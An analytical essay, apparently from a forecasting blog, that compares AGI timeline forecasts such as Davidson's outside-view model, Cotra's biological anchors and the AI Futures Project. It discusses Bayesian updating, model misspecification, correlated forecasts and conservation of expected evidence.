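The panel's answers can be converted into unconditional probabilities by multiplying by 80%. That gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Spreading the first 20% evenly over the years gives about 16% by 2036, and the odds become even in about 2057. (This is rough, since it multiplies one median by another and no single expert need hold this view.)

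Davidson's 8% for 2036 is therefore about half the probability that the panel's median expert's forecast now implies. His 20% for 2100 is a quarter of the panel's 80%, and the odds differ by a factor of 16. His 2100 figure is much further from current opinion than his 2036 figure, although public debate has concentrated on the latter.

This comparison is a little unfair to Davidson, because the panelists could use everything they know about AI and he deliberately didn't. The labelling of his results may have encouraged the comparison. Open Philanthropy's summary says that the framework "does not attempt to give all-things-considered probabilities", but a table in the same summary labels his combined figures "all-things-considered". He meant that the figures combine several ways of counting trials. A reader who saw only the table could easily take 8% for his complete view.

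Cotra's 2020 forecast did use evidence about the technology, and it doesn't look low by the panel's standard. It gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, against the panel's 16% for AGI, and its median of 2050 is seven years earlier than the panel's unconditional median. Her 2022 revision predicted a much earlier arrival than the panel does today. Transformative AI and the panel's AGI are defined differently, but they are similar enough that the definitions probably don't hide a large gap between the forecasts.

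Compared with Metaculus's forecast, all the early estimates in the table are too low. Its median of February 2033 implies a better than even chance of AGI by 2036, so even Cotra's 35% is too low. The AI Futures Project's staff think AGI has at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, while Cotra gave it that chance by 2036.

Davidson's figures are lower than almost any informed group would now give as a complete forecast, while Cotra's from 2020 are typical of one well-qualified panel. Which of today's groups deserves more trust is a separate question. The panel has a broader membership, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI's progress on the tests whose results are in, and Todd finds that superforecasters have underestimated the past 18 months of progress most. That counts somewhat against the panel's later dates. The AI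 Futures Project's newest forecast is much more exposed to a single error, because the Project names METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest reason for it. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence behind that report. In August, according to a reader's comment, Kokotajlo gave a 23% chance of AGI before 2028. Moving from there to between 35% and 65% within three months requires evidence with a likelihood ratio between 1.8 and 6.

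### Who moved, and by how much

The AI Futures Project has published an unusually detailed record of two people's changing medians for AGI:

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

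The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the AI Futures Project reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Between 2021 and April 2026, Lifland's median moved 27 years earlier and Kokotajlo's hardly moved, though both saw the same progress. Kokotajlo had already made his big change. His forecasts imply a median of around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, and by November 2020 he gave about a 50% chance that AI would pass a point of no return by 2030. The fast progress that followed was roughly what he expected, so it gave him little reason to change his date. Lifland had expected slower progress, and in July 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" it on the MATH and MMLU tests.

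A large revision therefore reflects the forecaster's starting point as much as the strength of the evidence. If Lifland's initial estimate had been 2030, the same six years of progress might have moved it by a year or two.

Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists have changed their forecasts little, at least recently. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters stayed within one point of their earlier answer. Over part of the same period, Redwood Research nearly doubled the chance it gave to full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%.

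Experts' median estimates for AGI have moved more than a decade earlier since 2022, but they are still close to those in an older survey. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an expert median for high-level machine intelligence between 2040 and 2050. The researchers surveyed in 2023 and the panelists of 2026 gave conditional or unconditional medians in or near that range.

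A forecast that hasn't changed can still reflect new evidence. Under Davidson's rule with calendar years as trials, each year without AGI pushes back the date by which AGI has even odds of arriving by two years. A group that started at 2045 and followed this rule would now give a date well past 2060. Experts who still say 2050 after ten more years without AGI must have seen something encouraging, or believed from the start that AGI depended on a threshold, such as a certain amount of computing power, that the world would reach at a roughly predictable time.

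### Does the shift show that the old forecasts were wrong?

Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift toward earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods, including surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. This would be a good argument if the methods were independent, but the people who use them read one another's work, and often say so.

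Lifland attributes his move from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 partly to spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. He thinks Cotra's 2022 revision may have influenced his previous move. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in early 2025 mainly because of an argument that Lifland and a colleague were developing. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project gave some weight to AI company researchers' continued predictions that AI research would soon be automated. The project didn't treat this as strong evidence, but reasoned that if no company researcher expected such automation by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

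Other researchers' views can also push a forecast toward later dates. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated how quickly AI's boost to programmers' speed was growing. Surveys at Anthropic suggested that the boost was doubling about every three and a half months, but he used a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to other researchers who thought the growth was slower.

It is sensible to learn from well-informed colleagues, but the resulting forecasts then contain less information than their number suggests. If n forecasts are equally reliable and every pair has a correlation of ρ, averaging them removes only as much error as averaging this many independent ones:

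$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 give about as much information as 1.7 independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.8, they give about as much as 1.2, so the other four add little to the first.

Some forecasters try to limit the problem. In a comment on *Broad timelines*, one says they give probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring to anyone, to avoid "deference cascades" in which each person updates on everyone else's updates. But they admit that their own views are hard to separate from other people's, because they formed them partly by talking to many people. If a forecaster who tries to separate the two can't fully do so, the answers of 2,778 surveyed researchers must also mix them.

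Even forecasters who never spoke to each other would have seen the same evidence from ChatGPT, benchmark scores and METR's time horizons. Their agreement shows that they interpret this evidence similarly, but it doesn't make the evidence any stronger.

The direction of a forecaster's revisions is also an unreliable guide to whether the earlier forecast was wrong. Lifland's median was 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 in January 2026. Treating the later forecast as a correction would have made 2031 look too early. By November, AGI still had not arrived, but he gave it at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, and the same reasoning would have made 2031 look too late.

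The reasons people give for changing their AGI estimates are better evidence than the fact that they changed them. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland cited faster growth in time horizons and the strong performance of Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone can check these claims and judge how much they matter, regardless of who else found them persuasive. A reason like "I spent time with people who expect AGI soon" justifies finding out what those people know, but it should lose most of its weight once a forecaster has done so.

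### Were the early estimates unreasonable at the time?

AI progress since 2020 can't make Davidson's calculation unreasonable, because he based it on how long ambitious technologies took in the past, not on progress in AI. To show that his 8% was a bad prior, a critic would have to argue that he chose the wrong comparable cases or drew the wrong rate from them, and could have argued this equally well in 2021. Davidson said at the time that other authors would have reached somewhat different numbers.

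Davidson also noted, in Open Philanthropy's summary, that people who thought the AI systems of the day were much worse than AGI might infer a very low probability of AGI by 2036. That inference was reasonable in the year after GPT-3, but most informed people would now use the same kind of evidence to raise his 8% estimate. Anyone who considered 8% generous for this reason was relying on a judgment about the technology that his calculation didn't include.

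Cotra's 2020 forecast has drawn harsher criticism. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, argues that Open Philanthropy's timelines were bad even then. In his view, the organisation took Cotra's median of 30 years as its working position, reached it by invalid reasoning and promoted it at the expense of saner views. He doesn't think it helps that people there publicly granted a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, which he compares to a respected expert on a sinking ship telling passengers it has a 10% chance of going down within the week.

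The analogy assumes that someone in 2020 could see the water coming in. Kokotajlo's forecast that November shows that a careful person using public information could arrive at a much shorter timeline. But it doesn't show that a longer one was unreasonable, since people can reasonably disagree when evidence is thin. One forecaster recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing the inputs that seemed wrong, and getting a median of around 2030. A model that gives 2030 or 2050 depending on inputs nobody could measure well isn't strong support for either date.

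A reply to Yudkowsky concedes that Cotra's dates were too late, mainly because her model left out how AI would speed up AI research before becoming transformative. But Open Philanthropy's own staff were working on this, and an engineer on the project adds that Davidson had the basic model of such a speedup in a spreadsheet by December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT. The reply also defends the 2020 forecast on the grounds that nearly everyone then assumed AGI was very far away, and hardly any argument about its date had much connection to evidence. By comparison, it says, Open Philanthropy took a weak argument seriously enough to act on the possibility of AGI within two decades.

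Another participant objects that being the best argument available isn't enough. If people could have produced an equally shaky argument for any other date, this one should hardly change anyone's mind. This is a fair point against anyone who moved their estimate to 2050 because of Cotra's report alone, and it applies equally to moving to 2030 because of the same spreadsheet.

By 2022 there was more evidence, but close observers still disagreed widely. After the surprise on the MATH test, Lifland gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 and a median of 2050. Cotra's median for transformative AI was 2040, and Kokotajlo's for AGI was between 2027 and 2029. It is hard to call any of these estimates unreasonable without deciding beforehand which one was right. The researchers' median that year was 2060, later than all three. Most respondents had probably spent far less time on the question, and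 their median moved 13 years in the next survey.

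## When should surprising progress make us discard a forecasting model?

When events surprise a forecaster, the mildest response is to keep the model and change its numbers. The AI Futures Project did this in April 2026, when new data moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 but the equations stayed the same. A forecaster with several models can also shift weight from those that predicted badly to those that predicted well. The most drastic response is to reject a model, even if nothing is ready to replace it. Too mild a response is risky because a wrong model with updated numbers can still produce a precise forecast with high confidence.

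### The least bad setting

Bayes' rule only moves probability between hypotheses that the forecaster has written down. If all of them are wrong, the model is misspecified, and updating can at best find the least bad one.

Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI system passes a certain kind of test 10%, 20% or 30% of the time, and gives each possibility equal weight. The system then passes 80 tests out of 100. That result is about eight trillion times as probable with a 30% pass rate as with a 20% one, so practically all the weight moves to 30%. Yet a system with a 30% pass rate would pass 80 or more tests in fewer than one in a trillion trillion runs of 100. The forecaster's arithmetic is correct, but it has left them almost certain of a pass rate that is badly wrong.

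The general result appears in Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*. After n observations, the weight on a setting θ is roughly proportional to

$$p(\theta)\, e^{-n\,(d(\theta)-d^{*})}$$

Here p(θ) is the setting's initial weight, d(θ) measures how badly it predicts each observation, and d* is the lowest value of d that any setting achieves. A perfect setting would have d = 0. In the example, d is 0.53 for the 30% pass rate and 0.83 for the 20% rate. The formula's confidence depends only on the gap between these values, so it is the same whether the best setting predicts very well or very badly.

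Gelman and Shalizi add that the least bad setting may not give accurate values for the quantities the analyst cares about, or even the best predictions. The resulting harm ranges from none to a great deal, depending on the model.

### Predictive checks

Gelman and Shalizi therefore recommend a test that stands outside the updating. The analyst fits the model, uses it to simulate many sets of data, and asks how often the simulations look like the real thing. If T is some summary of the data, such as the best benchmark score in a given year, the check is

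$$\Pr\left(T(\text{simulated}) \geq T(\text{observed})\right)$$

If only one simulation in a thousand reaches the observed score, something in the model is probably wrong.

This test doesn't require a rival model. Gelman and Shalizi point out that physicists at the start of the 20th century knew from Mercury's orbit and other anomalies that Newtonian physics had serious problems, before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. A failed check can also show what to fix. In work on American elections, Gelman and his collaborators first assumed that income affected votes equally in every state, but graphs of the data contradicted this. When the researchers let the effect vary by state, they found a much bigger gap between how rich and poor people voted in Mississippi than in Connecticut.

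Passing a check is weak evidence for a model unless a wrong model would probably have failed it. Gelman and Shalizi, following the philosopher Deborah Mayo, call such a check severe. A failed check isn't always reason to discard a model, because any simplified model fails somewhere given enough data. The analyst has to ask whether the failure affects the conclusion. Choosing the checks beforehand also helps, because a forecaster who runs 20 independent checks on a correct model has an 18% chance of finding at least one result that the model made only 1% likely.

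### How much trust one surprise should cost

Suppose a forecaster trusts a model at 95%, and the model gave a 1% chance of at least as much progress as actually occurred. (That isn't far-fetched. The superforecasters' 2022 forecasts for three AI tests implied about 1.7% if the results were moderately correlated.) The forecaster keeps the other 5% for a vague alternative, roughly "AI is less predictable than this", which gave the same progress a 20% chance. The alternative's new share is

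$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.20}{0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.01} = 51\%$$

If the model gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and the alternative gives 30%, the combined forecast rises from 9% to 19%. The model's own estimate stays at 8%, and most of the increase comes from the forecaster trusting the model less.

The answer depends heavily on two numbers that nobody can measure:

| Alternative's initial share | Chance it gave the progress | Its share afterwards |
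|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 51% |
| 1% | 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 5% | 21% |
| 0% | 20% | 0% |

The last row describes someone who never considered that the model might be wrong, and whom no surprise can therefore teach otherwise.

Gelman and Shalizi would object to the whole table. They argue that adding a "none of the above" option can't repair a model, because nobody knows how probable the data were under that option and the probability assumed has a large effect on the result. This is a good reason not to take the 51% literally. But the calculation shows that one surprise of this size can roughly halve a trusted model's credibility. At that point, it makes sense to stop updating and look for what is wrong with the model.

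### Discounting a model before it fails

A forecaster can also allow for error before any surprise. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated probability is really the probability of the event *if* the argument behind it is sound. With X for the event and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

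Their example is a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

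Ord and colleagues stress that the correction matters mainly for tiny probabilities. A one in a thousand chance of error would barely change a figure of 10%, but it is far too optimistic for a forecast of AGI. They divide failures into an inadequate theory, an inadequate model based on that theory, and a mistake in the calculations. Even if an AGI forecast had an 80% chance of resting on an adequate theory, a 60% chance of modelling it adequately and a 90% chance of correct calculations, there would be only a 43% chance that all three held.

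Discounting a model because it may be wrong raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. For estimates in between, the direction depends on what the forecaster would believe if the model were wrong, so people who discount the same model can move away from it in opposite directions.

### How the biological anchors model worked

Cotra's 2020 report is the best case for testing these ideas, because it had explicit inputs that events have since checked. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains the method. Cotra started from an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and assumed that an equally capable AI would need ten times as many. She then estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used six "anchors":

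| Anchor | Training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in a human childhood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| The same, with tasks lasting hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has information | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, with tasks lasting years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
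| Computation in all of animal evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Better algorithms would lower these requirements every year, while computing would get cheaper and companies would spend more on it. Transformative AI becomes possible when companies can afford the computing it requires, and Cotra's median date for this was about 2050.

### One bad number, or more?

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, reviewed what had gone wrong with Cotra's forecast. By then he considered a date in the 2050s for AGI implausible, although AGI still hasn't arrived. He thinks most of Cotra's assumptions have held up. AI did improve mainly through more computing power, and she came close on both spending and hardware prices. Her main error was in estimating how fast algorithms improve.

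Alexander relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who graded a later model by Davidson. That model, from 2023, isn't the outside-view calculation. It extended Cotra's method to include AI speeding up its own development. Crox compared its assumptions, most of which Cotra shared, with data and projections from Epoch AI:

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
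| Computing power for the largest training runs | about 2.8 times (implied) | 3.6 times |
| Both together ("effective compute") | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the gap in the last row comes from algorithms. An error in a growth rate is also much worse than an error of the same size in a fixed quantity, because it compounds. If a model underestimates yearly progress by a factor of 2.3, it underestimates ten years of progress by a factor of about 4,000. If AGI needed ten billion times the effective compute of GPT-3, it would take 18 years to get there at 3.6 times a year and less than ten years at 10.7 times a year. With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's later model predicts AGI in 2030 instead of 2043.

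Cotra took her rate mainly from the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used, in which the computing power needed to match an old system halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on narrow, well-defined problems. But later research found that efficiency improves much faster on tasks at the frontier than on matching an old system, an easy task on which researchers have already found most of the savings. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other major one.

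Changing one number would not have been enough to fix Cotra's model. Crox's rerun, which suggests that it would, used Davidson's model. Cotra assumed that better algorithms could cut the compute requirement for her most heavily weighted anchor by at most about 1,000-fold before 2100. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would reach that limit in a little over six years. Anyone who corrected the rate but kept the limit would have a model in which algorithmic progress stops around now.

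Her model also treated these inputs as single values instead of ranges. Astral Codex Ten credits Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, with noticing in the early 2020s that this made the forecast overconfident. Alexander's 2022 test shows how easily such overconfidence can go unnoticed. He changed the weights on the anchors, the growth of the economy, the spending limit and both rates of technical progress, and Cotra's median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Some of his changes pulled the date earlier while others pushed it later, so the small overall shift was weak evidence that the forecast was robust. The fastest algorithmic progress he tried was a halving every year and a half, so his test left out the rate that turned out to matter, Epoch AI's figure, which amounts to a halving every seven or eight months.

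Discounting the model as Ord and colleagues recommend would have helped somewhat. Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031. A reader in 2020 who thought the model had a 40% chance of being seriously wrong, and who would have said 25% if it was, should have given 16% overall.

### The case that the method was wrong

Yudkowsky criticized the method itself in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He saw no reason to think that the amount of computation in a brain, or in evolution, determines how much an AI needs. He also expected new discoveries to make the calculation irrelevant, because if current methods wouldn't reach AGI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

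Alexander illustrates the worry about anchors with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict space travel. The moon travels through space, so the scientist forecasts spaceships for the year when ships will be as big as the moon. The forecast would be worthless even if the trend in ship sizes were perfectly accurate. In Ord and colleagues' terms, the theory has failed, and changing the growth rate can't fix it.

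Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was half right about new discoveries. Forecast dates have moved earlier, as Yudkowsky argued they should, but because deep learning progressed faster, not because something replaced it. A reply to Alexander argues instead that reasoning models are just the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement therefore came from letting models work longer on each problem, which Cotra's model left out. Others answer that this gain is small compared with the many orders of magnitude Cotra's model spans, and that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

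This dispute is hard to settle because almost any improvement can be counted as "effective compute." If a new method makes a model better without a bigger training run, an analyst can record the gain as algorithmic progress and keep the framework. That makes effective compute a convenient way to describe progress, but it also means that fitting reasoning models into the framework isn't strong evidence for it.

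The same reply argues that the evolution anchor should have discredited the whole report. Cotra's estimate of the computation in evolution comes almost entirely from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have little to do with how human intelligence evolved. On this argument, if a process for generating hypotheses produces one like that, there is little reason to trust the others. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the brain-sized network with tasks of hours to days hardly changes the date. This shows that the result doesn't depend on nematodes, but not that the remaining anchor is any good.

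We will be able to test that fairly soon. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year, the nearly 10²⁷ FLOP used to train GPT-6 Astra are equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. This is far beyond the childhood anchor, which AI has passed without becoming AGI, and just short of the 10³⁰ FLOP anchor for tasks lasting minutes. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the largest training runs would reach the equivalent of 10³³ FLOP around the end of 2029. If they pass that level by a wide margin and AI still can't do most people's jobs, the anchor with the most weight will have failed, even if the growth rates fit well.

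The revised date of 2030 is not yet evidence for the model. Alexander remarks that it matches current opinion, but AGI hasn't arrived, and the people who hold that opinion have seen the same data.

### Did the conclusion come first?

Another possible explanation, suggested by a commenter on Alexander's review, is that social pressure had more or less settled the answer in advance. On this view, if Cotra had used the right rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. The commenter accuses her only of the motivated reasoning that most people fall into, not of dishonesty.

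In 2022, Alexander noticed that Cotra's forecast was suspiciously conventional. Four of her six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, even though their requirements differ enormously. Metaculus had a median of 2052, and an earlier survey of AI researchers had given 2062. But after looking into the details, he came to doubt his suspicion, because Cotra had only one suitable study of algorithmic progress to work from and most of her other inputs turned out to be about right.

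The commenter replies that Cotra had more freedom than this implies. In 2022, when Cotra moved her median about a decade earlier, she listed around five changes, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress, and she attributed them mainly to further thought and conversation rather than to events. The previous section's example of a forecaster who adjusted her spreadsheet and got 2030 also supports this.

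This shows that Cotra could have chosen a different date, but it doesn't show that pressure determined her choice. Her 2022 revision is mild evidence against that theory, since she moved the date by ten years before ChatGPT changed public opinion. Nobody can rule the theory out, though, and it affects how we should respond to the failure. A corrected model deserves a good deal of trust if the error was an honest mistake about one rate. But if forecasters choose inputs to suit a conclusion, a corrected model will follow the new conventional date, which is now around 2030.

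### When the equations move the date

The model behind *AI 2027* has changed for a different reason. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced it with a new one, which predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. With median inputs, the predicted date moved from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. Most of the difference came from a less optimistic treatment of how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all the coding. The group said that these modeling improvements changed its views more than new evidence did.

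Unlike the biological anchors date, which moved because data corrected an input, this one moved by years because the same people wrote better equations from much the same evidence. Running the old model thousands of times with different inputs couldn't have revealed the uncertainty in its equations, because every run used the same ones.

Lifland had allowed for some of it. When the old model gave December 2028, he said 2030, partly because the model might contain mistakes. When the new one gave late 2030, he said mid-2032, for similar reasons and also because a shortage of data might slow progress. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of discount, but Lifland also assumed that correcting unknown errors would move the forecast later. He was right to be cautious about the first model, but eleven months after the second was released, its forecast seemed too late rather than too early.

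AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that nobody should trust the model completely, but that combining modelling with intuition beats intuition alone. That is reasonable as long as the model's results can differ from the forecaster's intuition. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* combined three versions of the new model, which extrapolated time horizons, company revenue and the speedup that AI gives programmers. Each forecaster chose how to weight them. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him basically the same date for full automation of coding. But he had used his judgment to set the inputs for all three, and the update concedes that the group may have been subconsciously biased toward its existing views, though its members tried not to look at the results first.

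### Checks that point in opposite directions

The *AI 2027* scenario made many concrete predictions, so people can check it more easily than most forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. By August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. If AI were behind schedule by the same proportion on everything, the natural fix would be to slow down the whole scenario. At 65% of the pace, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

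By November, a single adjustment to the scenario's speed no longer worked. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. That put this measure five months ahead of the scenario, though in August it had lagged far behind the other measures. Naam found that the scenario's time horizons, at an 80% success rate, were 111 times as long as those observed on real work at OpenAI and 114 times as long as those at Google. Speeding up the scenario to match the first result would increase its error on the second.

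Some of these measurements may be wrong. The low end of METR's range for Anthropic's overall pace would imply a boost from AI of only about 1.2 times. But if both results are roughly right, AI can speed up research a lot without being able to do long pieces of real work alone, and a model that ties those two abilities closely together needs new equations.

The newer model also failed a check. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance that AI's boost would reach 1.7 times by November below 4%. If someone started with the 95% trust of the earlier example, and their vague alternative gave this outcome a 20% chance, the alternative's share would rise from 5% to at least 21%, which is a serious warning about the model but does not refute it.

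Lifland and colleagues responded partly by filtering the model to keep only the simulated futures in which the boost reached 1.7 times. In those, the median date for an AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers is February 2027. Filtering is a form of Bayesian updating, so it has the weakness that Gelman and Shalizi describe. It selects the few runs that fit best without showing whether they fit for the right reason. When the forecasters also required a boost of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later. They also used simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They looked for the cause of the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion. Until someone finds the cause, the February date deserves much less confidence than the simulations suggest.

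Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the surprise tested only half of the model. METR's report concerns how far AI has automated AI research. The model also assumes that an AI with superhuman research ability will soon surpass experts at nearly everything else, and people with long timelines mostly dispute that step. They argue that AI will still need data from other fields, which may be slow to collect. A forecaster who held this view before November should now expect automated AI research sooner, but has little reason to move their AGI date by the same amount.

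### Did Davidson's framework fail?

AI progress can't refute Davidson's outside-view model in this way, because the model gives no probabilities for levels of ability short of AGI. His projection of computing power was wrong, but it was an input to the model, and replacing it left the estimated probability of AGI by 2036 at around 8%.

The model can simulate only the date when AGI arrives. At the end of 2020, counting calendar years, it gave a 98.4% chance that AGI would not arrive within six years, and AGI did not arrive. This is not a severe test, because a forecaster who expected AGI in 2035 would have passed it almost as easily.

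Karl Popper, as Gelman and Shalizi recount, held that a theory is not scientific if no conceivable evidence could refute it, though it may have other virtues. One virtue of Davidson's model is that forecasters can't adjust it to fit the latest benchmark, so it gives them a fixed starting point while excitement about AI comes and goes. That makes it useful as a prior. But because the model leaves out most of the evidence, surprising progress can't contradict it, which would be a serious weakness in a complete forecast. Forecasters who still give 8% because "nothing has contradicted it" are mistaking this lack of testable predictions for successful ones.

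Other technologies can test the framework, however. Davidson's rule with a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a 40% chance of success within 200 years. Among the projects that succeed in that time, the median would take 75 years, which is also the median for his 11 historical successes. But a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives a median of 50 years, and 1/1,000 gives 91. We can't reliably distinguish between these values with only 11 cases, which Davidson chose partly by judgment. A longer list that included the failures would test the framework far better than any result from an AI company could.

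## Should forecasters have seen their own updates coming?

Most forecasters who have published AGI dates since 2020 now expect AGI sooner than they did at first, and some, like Lifland, made most of their updates in the same direction. Sometimes such forecasters should have made the whole change at once, but a steady trend isn't enough to show that.

### Why the average update must be zero

The relevant rule is conservation of expected evidence. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold after seeing the evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E that may or may not appear, the proof takes two lines:

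$$P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$
$$= P(H \text{ and } E) + P(H \text{ and not } E) = P(H)$$

The first step is the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because, if H is true, E either appears or doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster gives a hypothesis a 30% chance and is waiting for a piece of evidence that has a 90% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and a 50% chance if it is false. Overall, the evidence has a 62% chance of appearing. If it appears, the forecaster's probability rises to 44%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 8%. The forecaster knows that a rise is more likely than a fall but shouldn't raise the probability in advance, because the fall would be larger, and the average of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely each is, is still 30%.

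Bayesians can often predict the direction of their next update, especially when a question has a deadline, as Lewis (2023) explains in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), a post that tracks individual forecasters, makes the common mistake of saying that they shouldn't be able to. Davidson's calendar-year estimate for 2036, for example, fell from 4.2% to 2.6% after six years without AGI. In 2020 that outcome was 98.4% likely, but there was a 1.6% chance that AGI would arrive and raise the estimate to 100%, so the probability-weighted average of the two later estimates was still 4.2%. The isolated forecaster could therefore be right not to lower the estimate in 2020, despite being almost certain to lower it later.

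Updates can be predictable without a deadline too. Lewis imagines a forecaster who, in January 2022, gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of being re-elected president of France. If Macron was the likely winner, the next piece of news was also likely to favour him. Good news might raise the forecast to 63% and bad news might lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average of the possible new forecasts is still 60%. A forecaster who picks the right favourite will therefore often see a run of small rises.

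### Surprise at expected progress

In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that each time a much better AI model came out, many people became much more worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. That is reasonable for someone who didn't expect such a good model. But some of these people, including Carlsmith, had expected models to improve quickly, which makes their reaction harder to excuse.

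His example was GPT-6, which didn't exist yet. Someone gives it an 80% chance of being "scary smart", and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their overall figure should then be 42%. But the future model is hard to imagine vividly, so in advance they guess 20% instead of 50%, and their overall figure is 18%. When GPT-6 arrives and is as good as they expected, they jump to 50%.

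Carlsmith made this mistake himself. In 2021 he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the dangerous kind of AI would exist by then. Together these implied that he would put the risk at about 8% once such AI existed. He soon realised he would be far more worried than that, and more than doubled his 5% estimate.

The essay is about catastrophe, not dates, but the same reasoning applies to AGI forecasts. Neither term in the formula can be negative, so

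$$P(H) \geq P(E)\,P(H \mid E)$$

A forecaster might take AGI by 2036 seriously only once an AI meets Epoch AI's standard for an employee. If they see a 40% chance of that by the end of 2028, and would then give AGI by 2036 a 70% chance, their probability today must be at least 28%. If they say 10%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

The 70% could be the wrong number. Carlsmith notes that people who are afraid of flying know they will think a crash more likely once on board, but they shouldn't adopt that estimate beforehand. For AI, he tends to trust his later reactions more, because he will know more by then.

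The inequality also limits how much an expected result can change a forecast. An event that a forecaster considered 90% likely can raise any of their probabilities by at most a ninth, for example from 8% to 8.9%. Many forecasters in 2021 and 2022 could fairly say that they hadn't expected such fast progress. That excuse was weaker by 2025, when forecasts of benchmark scores had become much more accurate. Forecasters who were confident of that year's progress need another reason if they still moved their AGI estimates a lot when it came.

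### When a steady trend is reasonable

Carlsmith thinks people should generally expect to grow more confident in what they already believe. On this view, someone who considers AGI by 2036 unlikely should expect to find it less likely as time passes, and a steady rise in their probability estimate is a warning sign.

He also gives an exception, which he credits to Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of ending in a waterfall, and one waterfall in ten is deadly, so the passengers have an 8% chance of dying. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will say so. The passengers should expect to see no sign and to raise their estimate to 10%, even though they will probably survive. But the missing sign alone wouldn't justify raising it to 50%.

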